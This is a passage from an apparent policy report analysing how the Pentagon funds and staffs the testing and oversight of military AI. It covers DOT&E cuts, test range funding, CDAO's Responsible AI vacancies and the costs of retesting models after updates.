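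Some of the work may have moved to a separate DoD-wide line for test science and technology, which would grow from $1.7 billion in FY2026 to $3.8 billion in FY2027. That increase is nearly ten times the cut to DOT&E's account, so it could cover the technical projects from the third line. But the exhibit doesn't show a transfer, and money for better test equipment doesn't replace an independent reviewer who can reject a test plan.

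The promised savings are also difficult to find in the budget. DOT&E's account fell by only $12.6 million from FY2025 to FY2026. The FY2027 request would bring the reduction to $236 million, less than the $300 million Hegseth promised. Cutting $300 million from the FY2025 level would leave the office with less than $49 million a year.

### What Congress did

Congress didn't reverse the staff cuts, but it gave DOT&E more money for FY2026 than DoD had requested. After the reorganization, DoD asked for $318.1 million for the account in annual appropriations, and Congress provided $336.1 million. The extra $18 million seems to have gone to the main line, for which HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation* shows $133.5 million requested and $151.5 million enacted.

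DoD had also hoped to give the account $98 million in mandatory funding, apparently for live-fire testing. The FY2027 exhibit shows none of the 2025 reconciliation law's money going to DOT&E, so its total for FY2026 was $80 million less than DoD had planned.

In section 904 of the FY2026 defense authorization act, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also required resources for contracts with federally funded research centers such as IDA. DoD's FY2027 request for the office, the first under this rule, was one-third of the office's FY2026 budget. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows DoD isn't meeting the requirement. GAO's summary describes reduced capacity but doesn't conclude that DoD broke the law.

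Appropriators also gave DOT&E 60 days from the enactment of the FY2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. The report was due in early April 2026, but DOT&E hadn't submitted it by May. GAO said in June that the office was analyzing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

The FY2027 cut is still a request. Congress hadn't passed either the FY2027 authorization act or the defense appropriations act by early September, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the stopgap law that followed generally continues funding at the FY2026 rate. For now, this helps DOT&E, since a late budget delays cuts as well as increases. A stopgap law also paused layoffs across the government in November 2025, after DOT&E had issued six rounds of notices.

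### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. A Pentagon press release added that the change would return DOT&E to its intended role as an oversight body and place more trust in the services.

There is a reasonable case for this. Each service already has its own operational test agency, so a second review adds delay and expense. People can also die because a useful weapon arrives a year late. In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth said DoD meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". For the hypothetical drone, this might mean fielding a model that finds 60 of 100 trucks in snow, if analysts would find 40 on their own.

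Some people outside the administration accept part of the argument. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also led DoD acquisition, said DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He called the office burdensome but valuable, especially for its work on test plans and its reputation in Congress as an honest broker.

DoD has not published the review, so the claim of duplication is hard to check. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that DoD had given no justification for the reorganization as of May. They asked for the studies behind it, including the source of the $300 million estimate. DoD had earlier acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, was involved in the review.

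LaPlante argued that the Air Force's own test center might lack the influence to get a problem fixed, and that program managers and builders might not admit when a test was poor. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the smaller office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. A year later, GAO found that the office was still working but couldn't cover everything, a less severe assessment than Zacharias's prediction.

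Critics also point to faults that DOT&E's testing revealed. Warren's office cites a Marine Corps helmet with a defect that posed a serious risk of injury, and Army battlefield communications that were vulnerable to hacking. These cases show that operational testing can find dangerous faults, but the argument about duplication depends on how often the services would have found the same faults without DOT&E, which the cases don't show.

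If GAO is right that many schedule problems come from unrealistic plans, a smaller DOT&E would save less time than Hegseth expects. A program that allows no time to fix faults will be late whenever testers find one, whether they work for DOT&E or the service.

The motive for the cuts is also disputed. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that DOT&E's plan to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defense system had partly triggered them. Zacharias and another former official suspected that DoD wanted to field Golden Dome and other new systems very quickly. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the program, and no public document confirms the link.

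The case for independent review is stronger for AI than for a familiar truck or radio, because test methods are less settled and a small change to the test images can greatly improve a model's score. LaPlante warned that DoD would need more outside experts as it used more AI and complex software. DOT&E could in principle meet that need with a small staff and a few excellent contractors, but the reorganization cut both.

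### What DOT&E says about AI

DOT&E published its latest annual report in March 2026, one month before DoD released its FY2027 request, which would cut the office's budget. In the introduction, Quade lists AI and autonomy among the technologies that testers must keep pace with. He calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure, partly so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI. The request's large increase for test technology fits that appeal, but the cut to DOT&E fits less well with his statement that testers need deep, up-to-date expertise.

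Quade also wants operational testers to draw on much more data from outside their own tests, including data from contractors' tests, developmental tests and troops' early use of software. Programs would build diagnostics into their software to detect problems sooner. He describes "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

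This could suit an AI model that changes every quarter. The hypothetical drone's testers could use records of real alerts to see where the model performed poorly, then reserve test flights for those conditions. But they would rely more heavily on data from the contractor and the program office, both of which want the model to succeed. Someone independent would still have to check how those two collected the data and what they left out, and a smaller DOT&E has fewer people to do that.

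In the introduction, Quade also says it is "more critical than ever" to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who operate AI, often through surveys. This requires trials with real users, the part of testing that managers of a hurried program may be most tempted to shorten.

### Test reports disappear from public view

On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO (2026). The office's oversight lists also became harder to find. DoD called the removal a proactive step to strengthen operational security. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

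This concern is plausible because a model can compare thousands of pages much faster than an analyst can, and facts that are harmless separately may reveal a pattern together. But the older reports had been public for years, so a capable adversary probably already had copies. On August 17, anyone who had the addresses could still open the files on the same DoD website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that by the end of the month, visitors needed a DoD identity card to open the collection. POGO has posted its own copies.

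The removal may also be illegal. One federal law requires DOT&E to give Congress a version of its annual report that is unclassified and free of distribution limits. Another generally requires DoD to publish reports it must send to Congress. Warren and Norcross have asked DoD to restore the collection. In 2018 and 2022, before the 2025 reorganization, POGO had already warned about reduced access to DOT&E's findings.

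Outsiders now have a harder time judging how a military AI system was tested. The oversight list could show whether DOT&E was responsible for a program, and the annual report might include what testers had found and which tests they couldn't carry out. POGO's archive preserves only the old documents. If DoD also keeps the next report off its public website, outsiders will have to depend on what Congress releases, GAO's audits and leaks to the press.

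## Paying for shared test ranges, tools and specialists

The hypothetical drone program could pay for its own tests with its $8 million, but those tests depend on land, airspace, equipment and people that no single program could afford. DoD pays for most of these centrally and lets programs share them. Even a program with a full test budget may therefore have to wait because another program has booked the range, nobody has built the right target, or a specialist position is vacant.

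### What one program can't buy

To test the drone's model over snow, the team needs airspace closed to other traffic, a network that can carry classified imagery, and instruments that record each truck's actual location. It also needs trucks that look like an opponent's. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the office's latest annual report, calls for movable replicas of enemy air defense vehicles with realistic coatings, reflectivity, camouflage and decoys. A recognition model needs similar targets, since a test against American trucks may not show whether it can find an opponent's.

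Suppose a set of realistic replicas costs $6 million and lasts ten years. The hypothetical drone program would spend three-quarters of its test money on them and might use them for two weeks. If 12 programs shared the cost, each would pay $500,000.

The same reasoning applies to secure computing and test software. Once someone has written a program that alters pictures to imitate fog, it can help test almost any image model. Specialists are harder to share, because each can work on only one test at a time. The drone team might need an expert in attacking AI models for six weeks a year. That isn't enough work for a full-time job, but if several programs want the expert during the same six weeks, the drone team's test could slip by months.

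### Who pays for a range

DoD calls its main test sites the Major Range and Test Facility Base. In the FY2003 defense authorization act, Congress set out how DoD should divide the sites' costs. The service or agency that owns a site covers its overhead and upkeep. A DoD program that tests there pays only the direct costs of its test, such as fuel, extra working hours and any targets it destroys.

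Test facilities are expensive to run and maintain. The Air Force requested $1,098.9 million for FY2026 to operate, sustain and modernize its test center and related facilities, according to HigherGov's *Test and Evaluation Support*. The Navy requested $463.7 million for a budget line that pays for maintenance, operations and overhead at its own major sites, according to HigherGov.

Central funding protects ranges from losing their users. For example, a range with fixed costs of $60 million a year might host one test for each of 100 programs. If it charged programs for everything, each would pay $600,000 on top of the direct costs of its test. If 20 programs switched to simulation to save money, the remaining 80 would have to pay $750,000 each, and some of them would probably leave too. When the range's owner pays the fixed costs, programs pay only the direct costs and have less reason to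 skip live tests.

But these charges don't reflect how scarce range time is. The direct costs of a week in January may be no higher than those of a week in June, even if five programs want the January week. The range has to choose among them by priority, and the small hypothetical drone program would probably rank below a new fighter or missile.

A service pays to maintain its range even when another service's programs benefit, so it has a reason to postpone repairs that mainly help others. Programs have little reason to pay for improvements either. If the drone team bought better instruments for a range, later users would get them almost free, so each program may wait for another to buy them.

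### The Test Resource Management Center

Congress created the Test Resource Management Center partly to prevent this kind of neglect. The center is part of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. By law, the services and defense agencies must send it their proposed test budgets before sending them to the comptroller. The director then reports to the Secretary of Defense by January 31 on whether those budgets are adequate. If the director doesn't certify a budget, the Secretary must tell Congress.

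This gives the director some influence, but the deadline falls shortly before the President's budget is due, so a service that waited for the formal report would have only days to add money. The director therefore has to raise problems while the service is still writing its proposal. The review is also better suited to finding an underfunded range than a single missing test, so it would probably miss a $3 million shortfall in the hypothetical drone's test budget.

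The center also has money of its own, which it spends through three investment programs:

- Test and Evaluation Science and Technology develops new ways to test. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023), it speeds the move of new technologies from laboratories to testers and makes use of industry's advances in modeling, simulation and networking.
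- The Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program develops major test equipment that several services can use.
- The Joint Mission Environment Test Capability connects ranges and laboratories, so that an aircraft in one state can take part in a test with a simulator in another.

The Department of War's FY2027 research budget exhibit shows rapid growth. Rounding slightly affects the totals.

| Investment program, $ million | FY2025 actual | FY2026 annual | FY2026 mandatory | FY2027 request |
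|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | 305 | 961 | 713 | 3,834 |
| Central Investment Program | 804 | 808 | None | 1,154 |
| Joint Mission Environment | 192 | 190 | 250 | 235 |
| Total | 1,301 | 1,958 | 963 | 5,223 |

The FY2027 request for the three programs is four times what DoD spent on them in FY2025. Science and Technology accounts for 90 percent of the increase. The network program would get less than in FY2026, but only because it received $250 million in one-time mandatory funds that year. Its annual appropriation would rise by 24 percent.

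None of the three lines has a separate amount for testing AI or autonomous systems. The exhibit also doesn't show which line received the reconciliation law's $124 million for the center's AI capabilities. Some of the $3.8 billion for test technology will probably help AI programs, but the money could also pay for tests of hypersonic missiles, lasers or satellites.

Spending on autonomous weapons would grow much faster. DoD requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in FY2027, up from $226 million in FY2026. That is more than ten times the request for all three test investment programs. About 98 percent of the group's request depends on mandatory funding that Congress may not approve. If Congress approved it, many more autonomous systems would need time at the ranges.

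The test money faces a different risk, because all of it is in the annual request. A stopgap that continues the regular FY2026 rate would fund the three programs at only 37 percent of the requested level.

Funding for test oversight would fall despite the growth elsewhere. Besides the cut to DOT&E, the defense-wide line for developmental test and evaluation would drop from $37.0 million to $35.1 million.

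Congress may change how the center works. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as it came out of committee in June, has a section on a test repository and regional test hubs run by the center. Another section would require test and training corridors for small drones. A section of the Senate bill, listed on the legislative tracking site Bill Sponsor, would restrict some of the center's money for test instruments until it reports on a common design for instruments used with unmanned vessels. Regional hubs could help a small program that can't get time at a major range. A repository could save it from collecting data that another program already has, if that program is willing to share.

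### Gaps at the ranges

DOT&E's resources chapter lists dozens of needs. Several would affect a drone that uses AI:

| What testers need | Why it matters for AI or drones |
|---|---|
| Larger, connected areas of airspace | Modern weapons and sensors reach farther than the ranges allow |
| Safe areas for operating several unmanned systems, with radio frequencies and instruments | Testers need to see how the systems affect a mission when they work together |
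| A credible simulated range for autonomous systems | Developers can run the real software and hardware against simulated conditions |
| Data systems that collect and process results automatically | Analysts can examine more test data sooner |
| Staff who understand software integration and data analytics | Testers can measure how well an AI system performs and how risky it is |

More money could help with all of these needs, but some also depend on other things. The ranges can't expand their airspace without the Federal Aviation Administration, which must also consider airlines' needs. Realistic models of enemy weapons require good intelligence. DOT&E says recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. It adds that rival militaries are developing weapons faster than DoD can develop and validate detailed models of them.

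Test infrastructure also takes time to build. The Missile Defense Agency received $530 million in FY2025 toward replacing two aging ships that track missiles during flight tests in the Pacific. The first replacement is due to be fully operational in FY2030 and the second in FY2031, but the money covers only part of the second. A simulated range for drones should take less time to build than a ship.

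The chapter has limits as evidence. DOT&E doesn't estimate what most of the needs would cost, rank them or say which programs had to cancel tests because those needs were unmet. Test officials also have an interest in asking for more equipment. Still, many of the requests are specific, and the FY2027 increase suggests that DoD accepts at least part of the argument.

DOT&E also plans to study how recent cuts to the test workforce have affected expertise in emerging technology. If the losses are serious, some of the new equipment could arrive before DoD has enough people who know how to use it.

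### Shared tools for testing AI

The Test Resource Management Center serves every kind of weapon, while CDAO was meant to provide more of the resources that AI programs all need. One of its products is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of open-source software for testing AI models, mainly those that recognize objects in images. Testers can use it to check whether their images differ from the training data, add blur or other distortions, and attack a model with deceptive inputs. The tools use common formats, so a team can replace one model with another without rewriting all its test code.

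These tools could remove much of the programming work for the hypothetical drone program. The team would still have to photograph trucks in snow, find someone who could interpret the results, and run the software where its data is. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that a Marine Corps official responding to a 2025 GAO survey said DoD's tools for Responsible AI, the department's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, weren't available in the classified environment. An Air Force response said that companies' proprietary models offered too little visibility into their data and algorithms. A free test tool can't fix that if the contract doesn't give the government access to this information.

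GAO explains that, under DoD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, the services and agencies must find their own money and staff to carry out much of CDAO's guidance. This lets each service adapt the work to its own systems, but a service can also agree with the guidance and still not budget for it.

### What happened to CDAO's budget lines

The Department of War's budget exhibit lists three research lines with CDAO's name for FY2025. In FY2026 only one of them had any money, and their combined total fell by 96 percent. Two other lines grew at the same time.

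| Budget line, $ million | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines named for CDAO | 349.5 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| Alpha-1 development | 48.5 | 645.9 | 1,469.8 |
| Enterprise platforms, in the software pilot line | None | 387.2 | 481.8 |

DoD may still be paying for CDAO's work through the other two lines, which gained far more in FY2026 than CDAO's lines lost. But the exhibit doesn't show a transfer, and it doesn't list the shared test tools or the assurance staff separately in any of these lines, so the tools and staff could have received more money, less or none.

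CDAO's move under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering probably did not cause the change. DoD finished sending Congress its FY2026 request in June 2025 and moved CDAO in August. The FY2026 column shows what Congress enacted, not what DoD requested, so Congress could have rearranged the lines later. Still, the dates suggest that DoD may have planned the new budget structure before it planned the move.

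Since the move, one under secretary has overseen AI adoption, AI assurance, developmental test policy and the Test Resource Management Center. That could make it easier to put CDAO's software on the center's networks, or to use the center's money for AI test data. It also leaves one official to settle conflicts between speed and assurance.

### Three of ten posts filled

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is tasked with building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and with removing policy obstacles. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing GAO's October 2026 audit, reports that CDAO had filled three of them by February 2026.

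DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by then, or 126 for each of the three employees, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, since the services have their own staff and many of the 378 may be simple office tools. But three people could examine only a few systems closely and would have little time left to help a small drone program design its tests.

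The department also had trouble coordinating the work. Its Responsible AI Working Council, a permanent group for sharing problems and methods, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of DoD told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during those months. The Air Force, for example, found it hard to learn what other organizations were doing while it built its own oversight system. The council has met since then, but Bot Mutiny reports that it still has no charter and that GAO thinks it could lapse again.

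By April 2026, DoD had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. This number is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks remain. Lacking a common test method is a bigger problem for a team than lacking a finished training brochure, but each counts as one task.

### Ten AI projects

GAO also surveyed ten parts of DoD between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their projects included automatic target recognition, which is also the hypothetical drone's task.

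EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

- Four respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched DoD's six basic principles for Responsible AI, which it calls tenets.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.
- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
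- Nine organizations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.

The result on requirements may be the most important for testing, because testers usually measure a system against its requirements. A program whose requirements never included reliable or traceable results may not budget to test for them. The other six projects did not necessarily all have matching requirements, since some respondents may have been unsure. A project without matching requirements could also have tested its model thoroughly for other reasons.

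The answers on monitoring describe plans, but they don't show whether the seven projects had the money or staff to carry them out, or whether anyone would act on a warning. The three respondents who didn't know may have been the wrong people to ask. But if nobody in an office knows who will monitor a model after deployment, the office probably hasn't budgeted for it.

The ten projects make up less than 3 percent of the 378 that DoD reported, and GAO cautions that the results don't represent the department as a whole. The survey also took place while the council wasn't meeting, apart from its return in August. GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026, but a new survey might find better coordination.

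### Money, hiring and priorities

A shortage of money doesn't easily explain the vacant posts. Filling all seven would cost $1.75 million a year, even at a generous $250,000 each. DoD requested $58.5 billion for AI and command and control in FY2027, more than 33,000 times as much. An authorized post still needs a funded salary, and CDAO may never have had one for all ten. But senior leaders could have found such a small sum if they had considered the posts important.

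The reorganization is a better explanation. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring. DoD had also frozen most civilian hiring at the end of February 2025, six months before the office moved. The freeze may have made the shortage worse, but by then CDAO had had more than a year to fill posts authorized in 2023. Measuring the freeze's effect would require knowing how many of those posts were filled just before it began.

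DoD also has an older problem with hiring for AI. GAO had earlier found that the department hadn't finished defining its AI workforce, so it couldn't say which jobs required AI skills or how many such workers it would need, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. More money for salaries wouldn't solve that problem. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026.

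The council seems to have lapsed mostly because of priorities, since a meeting of existing staff costs very little. CDAO officials said other work had taken precedence, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Both were reasonable things to work on, but a larger staff might have managed them and the council too, so a lack of money for staff may have contributed indirectly.

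DoD's January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI first" force and set new timelines for developing AI. It also described Responsible AI as using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That emphasis differs from the testing and monitoring that officials had described as the division's job. A program manager could reasonably conclude from the strategy that delivering a model late would cause more trouble than submitting a thin test report.

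By contrast, a lack of money convincingly explains many of the gaps at the ranges. Testers can't use realistic enemy vehicles that DoD hasn't bought, and even a motivated manager can't connect two ranges without a network. The large FY2027 request could ease those shortages over several years, but it would do little about the seven vacancies, because filling them requires a decision to hire.

DoD agreed with both of GAO's new recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. As of late October 2026, both were still open, and GAO had set no completion date. On November 13, DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. DoD said existing programs will continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence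 Office* (2026).

The new name doesn't change the office's staffing, but it has become harder to examine the office from outside. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's redesigned website names only two leaders. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior roles were unfilled, and Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven program or provide a current organization chart.

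## Paying to retest AI after it is fielded

A program's first tests show how one version of its model performs. After fielding, developers update the model, units use it in new places and opponents adapt to it, so the program needs money for retesting every year that the model stays in service. The amount depends partly on how often the supplier releases updates, which the program may not control.

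### What should trigger a retest

A new version is the most obvious reason to retest, but a model's performance can also change even if the software stays the same. In its April 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO calls a decrease in reliability over time "model drift." The table applies the main reasons to retest to the hypothetical drone program.

| Trigger | Example | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
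| New model version | The supplier retrains the model | Every earlier condition, scored separately |
| New data | The drone gets a different camera | Pictures of the same scenes from both cameras |
| New theater | A unit moves from desert to forest | Local terrain, weather and vehicles |
| New users or uses | A commander starts choosing targets from alerts meant for counting trucks | A trial with those users and that task |
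| Observed drift | Analysts reject more alerts than they did last month | Recent footage, including footage without alerts |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial pictures. Its officials told GAO they expected the model to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training imagery, a problem that military models can also have in a new theater. They had also found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, but they didn't document this, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known.

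A trigger can lead to a test only if someone notices it. The supplier usually announces a new version, but a unit that moves its drones to another region may not think to tell the program office. The program could list the triggers in its test strategy and assign a named person to watch for each one.

### How large a retest should be

Few changes need the full $0.5 million retest. The right size for a retest depends on how much has changed, how much harm an error could do, how many decisions people would make before noticing it, and how easily they could return to the old version. If the drone's developers change only the color of the alerts, a run through stored pictures and a quick check with an analyst may be enough. If a commander starts using the alerts to choose targets, the program needs a trial with real users even if the model hasn't changed.

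Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, made a similar distinction, telling GAO that "high-impact" uses need extra testing and continued monitoring. The White House budget office applies that term to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety.

The size of a test also limits what it can detect. Suppose the drone's model has been finding 85 percent of trucks in snow. A retest with 100 independent pictures has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence (1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100)). It would very likely reveal a fall to 70 percent but would probably miss a fall to 80 percent. Halving the margin to 3.5 points takes 400 pictures. Testers can learn more from the same pictures by running both the old and new versions of the model on them and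 examining the cases where the two disagree.

### From four updates a year to twelve

If the hypothetical program's supplier moves from quarterly to monthly updates, the program will need twelve retests a year instead of four. At $0.5 million each, they will cost $6 million, but the program has only the $2 million it budgeted about two years earlier for four retests. If it requests the other $4 million through the ordinary budget process, it will wait 16 to 26 months, and the model will change about once a month during that time.

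The program has five main ways to cope. All the costs below are invented.

| Choice | Yearly cost | What speaks for it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 12 updates lightly | $2 million, or about $167,000 each | Testers can catch large faults in every version | Performance in one condition declines slowly over several versions |
| Combine three updates in each quarterly release | $2 million | Every version that units receive gets a full retest | Urgent fixes arrive late, and testers can't easily tell which update caused a fault |
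| Automate repeat tests and add two full retests | $1.6 million, after $1.5 million to build the system | Testers can repeat the same checks within hours | Scores stay high while users' complaints increase |
| Hold each version until there is money for a full retest | $2 million | Units never receive an untested version | Eight versions are waiting after a year, and units are using an old one |
| Fully test four updates and field the other eight untested | $2 million | Fixes reach units immediately | Someone finds the error during a mission, or nobody finds it |

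Light testing can miss a gradual decline. If the tests can't detect a two-point drop, and testers compare each version only with the one before it, a model could lose 24 points over twelve updates without failing a test. Testers can avoid this by also comparing each version with the one that passed the original full test.

Automation is probably the best basis for a program with monthly updates, since most of the cost is upfront and each run is cheap. In the example, twelve automated runs at $50,000 each cost $0.6 million, and two full retests cost $1 million. That leaves $0.4 million of the yearly budget for new pictures, which the program will need because the stored ones gradually stop resembling what the drone sees. A program that didn't plan for the initial $1.5 million has to take it from the first year's retests or wait for a later budget.

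Automated tests that use classified pictures may also have to compete with training and daily operations for the same secure computers. James Mazol, DoD's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the department couldn't use commercial data centers to train a model on a classified dataset (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol called computing power one of DoD's biggest challenges.

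Combining updates works well when most of them are small improvements. In the example, the first update in each batch waits two months, which may be too long if it fixes a security hole. The program could release that fix sooner, after a light test. Holding every version for its own full retest is harder to defend, because newer versions will have replaced most of the backlog by the time testers reach it.

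Fielding an untested version can also be reasonable if the current one has a known and serious fault, but the program should then limit the new version to a few units and keep the old one ready. In either case, it helps to have a contract that lets the program stay on a tested version for a set period. Without one, the program may have to adopt new versions on the supplier's schedule.

### The 30-day goal

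DoD's leaders want updates to reach users faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed CDAO to arrange with suppliers for DoD to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future. For each of seven "pace-setting projects", he required the organizations due to use the system to first demonstrate it within six months, with monthly progress reports to the Deputy Secretary.

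Hegseth also said these projects' measures of deployment speed would become benchmarks for programs across DoD, according to the Air Force's Air University.

Thirty days leaves little time to design and run a new test. If security approval and installation took 20 of those days, the hypothetical drone's testers would have 10 left to run the model, study the results and report a fault. They could repeat an automated test, but they probably couldn't book a test range or find a military unit for a trial.

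The strategy is partly unclear about testing. Hegseth wrote that DoD must eliminate "blockers" to, among other things, data sharing, test and evaluation, and contracting. This could mean removing obstacles that slow tests down, or treating the tests themselves as obstacles. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favors the second reading.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that aren't in law. The board therefore can't waive the operational testing that the law requires of major programs. However, it might be able to waive many of the detailed rules for testing AI, which are in DoD manuals, including the rule that test data must be independent of training data.

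Hegseth pointed to existing program budgets, the 2025 reconciliation law and a reserve that DoD withholds from other budgets as sources of money. The memo gives no amounts and doesn't set aside a share for testing. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A good measure of mission effects could reveal a faulty model, but funding based on the number of users would favor a popular one even if it was often wrong.

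Parts of the strategy could help testers. Programs must document their systems' interfaces well enough for another company to connect to them without the main contractor, which should also make it easier to attach test tools. DoD will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, so more units may try these systems in realistic conditions. The 30-day goal could also improve safety, because an old model may have faults that its supplier has already fixed.

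### The spread of GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, a DoD platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, is one of the seven projects. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that DoD announced it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilians and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini.

The number of DoD personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). By September, GenAI.mil had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to an official (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million people counted as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half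 a million ‘power users’*).

GenAI.mil gained users faster than it gained new models. OpenAI announced on February 9 that it was bringing ChatGPT to the platform, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported that the launch was expected in early July, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. DoD added ChatGPT on August 31, 203 days after the announcement and following months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The delay suggests that security work alone can take much longer than a month. It doesn't show that DoD will miss its 30-day goal for updates, because connecting a new supplier to a secure network takes more work than updating a model already there.

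DoD cleared the platform's models to handle sensitive unclassified information. That approval concerns data protection, and a chatbot that protects data can still give wrong answers. The 2024 AI test manual offers little help in checking those answers because DOT&E left generative AI out of it.

Rogelberg notes that the quality of the work people produce with these tools is still in doubt. Michael said AI could reduce the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Even if a specialist then spent 20 hours checking the facts, the report would take only 25 hours. For office work like this, DoD could use some of the time it saves to do much more checking.

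### Who pays to evaluate a subscription

A chatbot subscription may have no program manager with a test budget, and the supplier can change the model during the contract. Buying AI as a service is common, and most of the contracts and agreements GAO examined for its April 2026 review were for services.

The supplier, a central office or the organization using the model could pay for its evaluation. A supplier knows the model best and can include the cost in the subscription price, but it has an interest in good results and may not have access to classified data. A central office can test the features that matter to everyone, but only the users can judge whether the model works for their own tasks.

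Splitting retests between a central office and the individual programs is usually cheapest. Suppose ten programs like the hypothetical drone's subscribe to the same model. If each pays for its own $0.5 million retest, retesting a new version costs them $5 million. If a central office runs the common tests for $0.3 million and each program spends $0.2 million testing the model with its own pictures and users, the total is $2.3 million. CDAO would be a natural choice for the central office, but it would need more staff.

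GSA already does something similar for civilian agencies. Its officials told GAO that they run leading models through a set of performance tests and compare the results over time, partly to decide whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GSA chose to pay for its chatbot service by usage because it didn't expect most employees to use it much. Under usage-based pricing, each test question may add to the bill, so an evaluation with a million questions could need its own budget.

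License fees can also leave less money for tests. One supplier proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that helps a new combat vehicle find targets. The total would have exceeded $500 million a year, and the Army rejected the offer. A program that discovered such a fee late might well try to save money on retesting.

GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by DoD, and 44 related contracts and agreements. The purchases aren't a representative sample, but officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, said there were no well-defined universal tests because AI services are so varied and complex.

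All five also found ordinary purchasing too slow for AI. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared AI infrastructure and testing services, said that developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't match how AI works. Veterans Affairs officials said a standard contract could take two years to award.

An agency that buys AI quickly can lose the ability to require testing later. To meet a deadline, FEMA bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning through an existing contract, which was quicker than writing a new one. But this limited the terms FEMA could add, and officials said they couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

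Guidance from the White House budget office calls for agencies to monitor AI throughout a purchase and, in independent evaluations, to use data the supplier can't access. To follow it, an agency needs the right to test each new version, advance notice of changes, and enough time with the old and new versions to compare them. The agency should secure these terms, like access to training data, before signing the contract.

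### Maven's path to an established program

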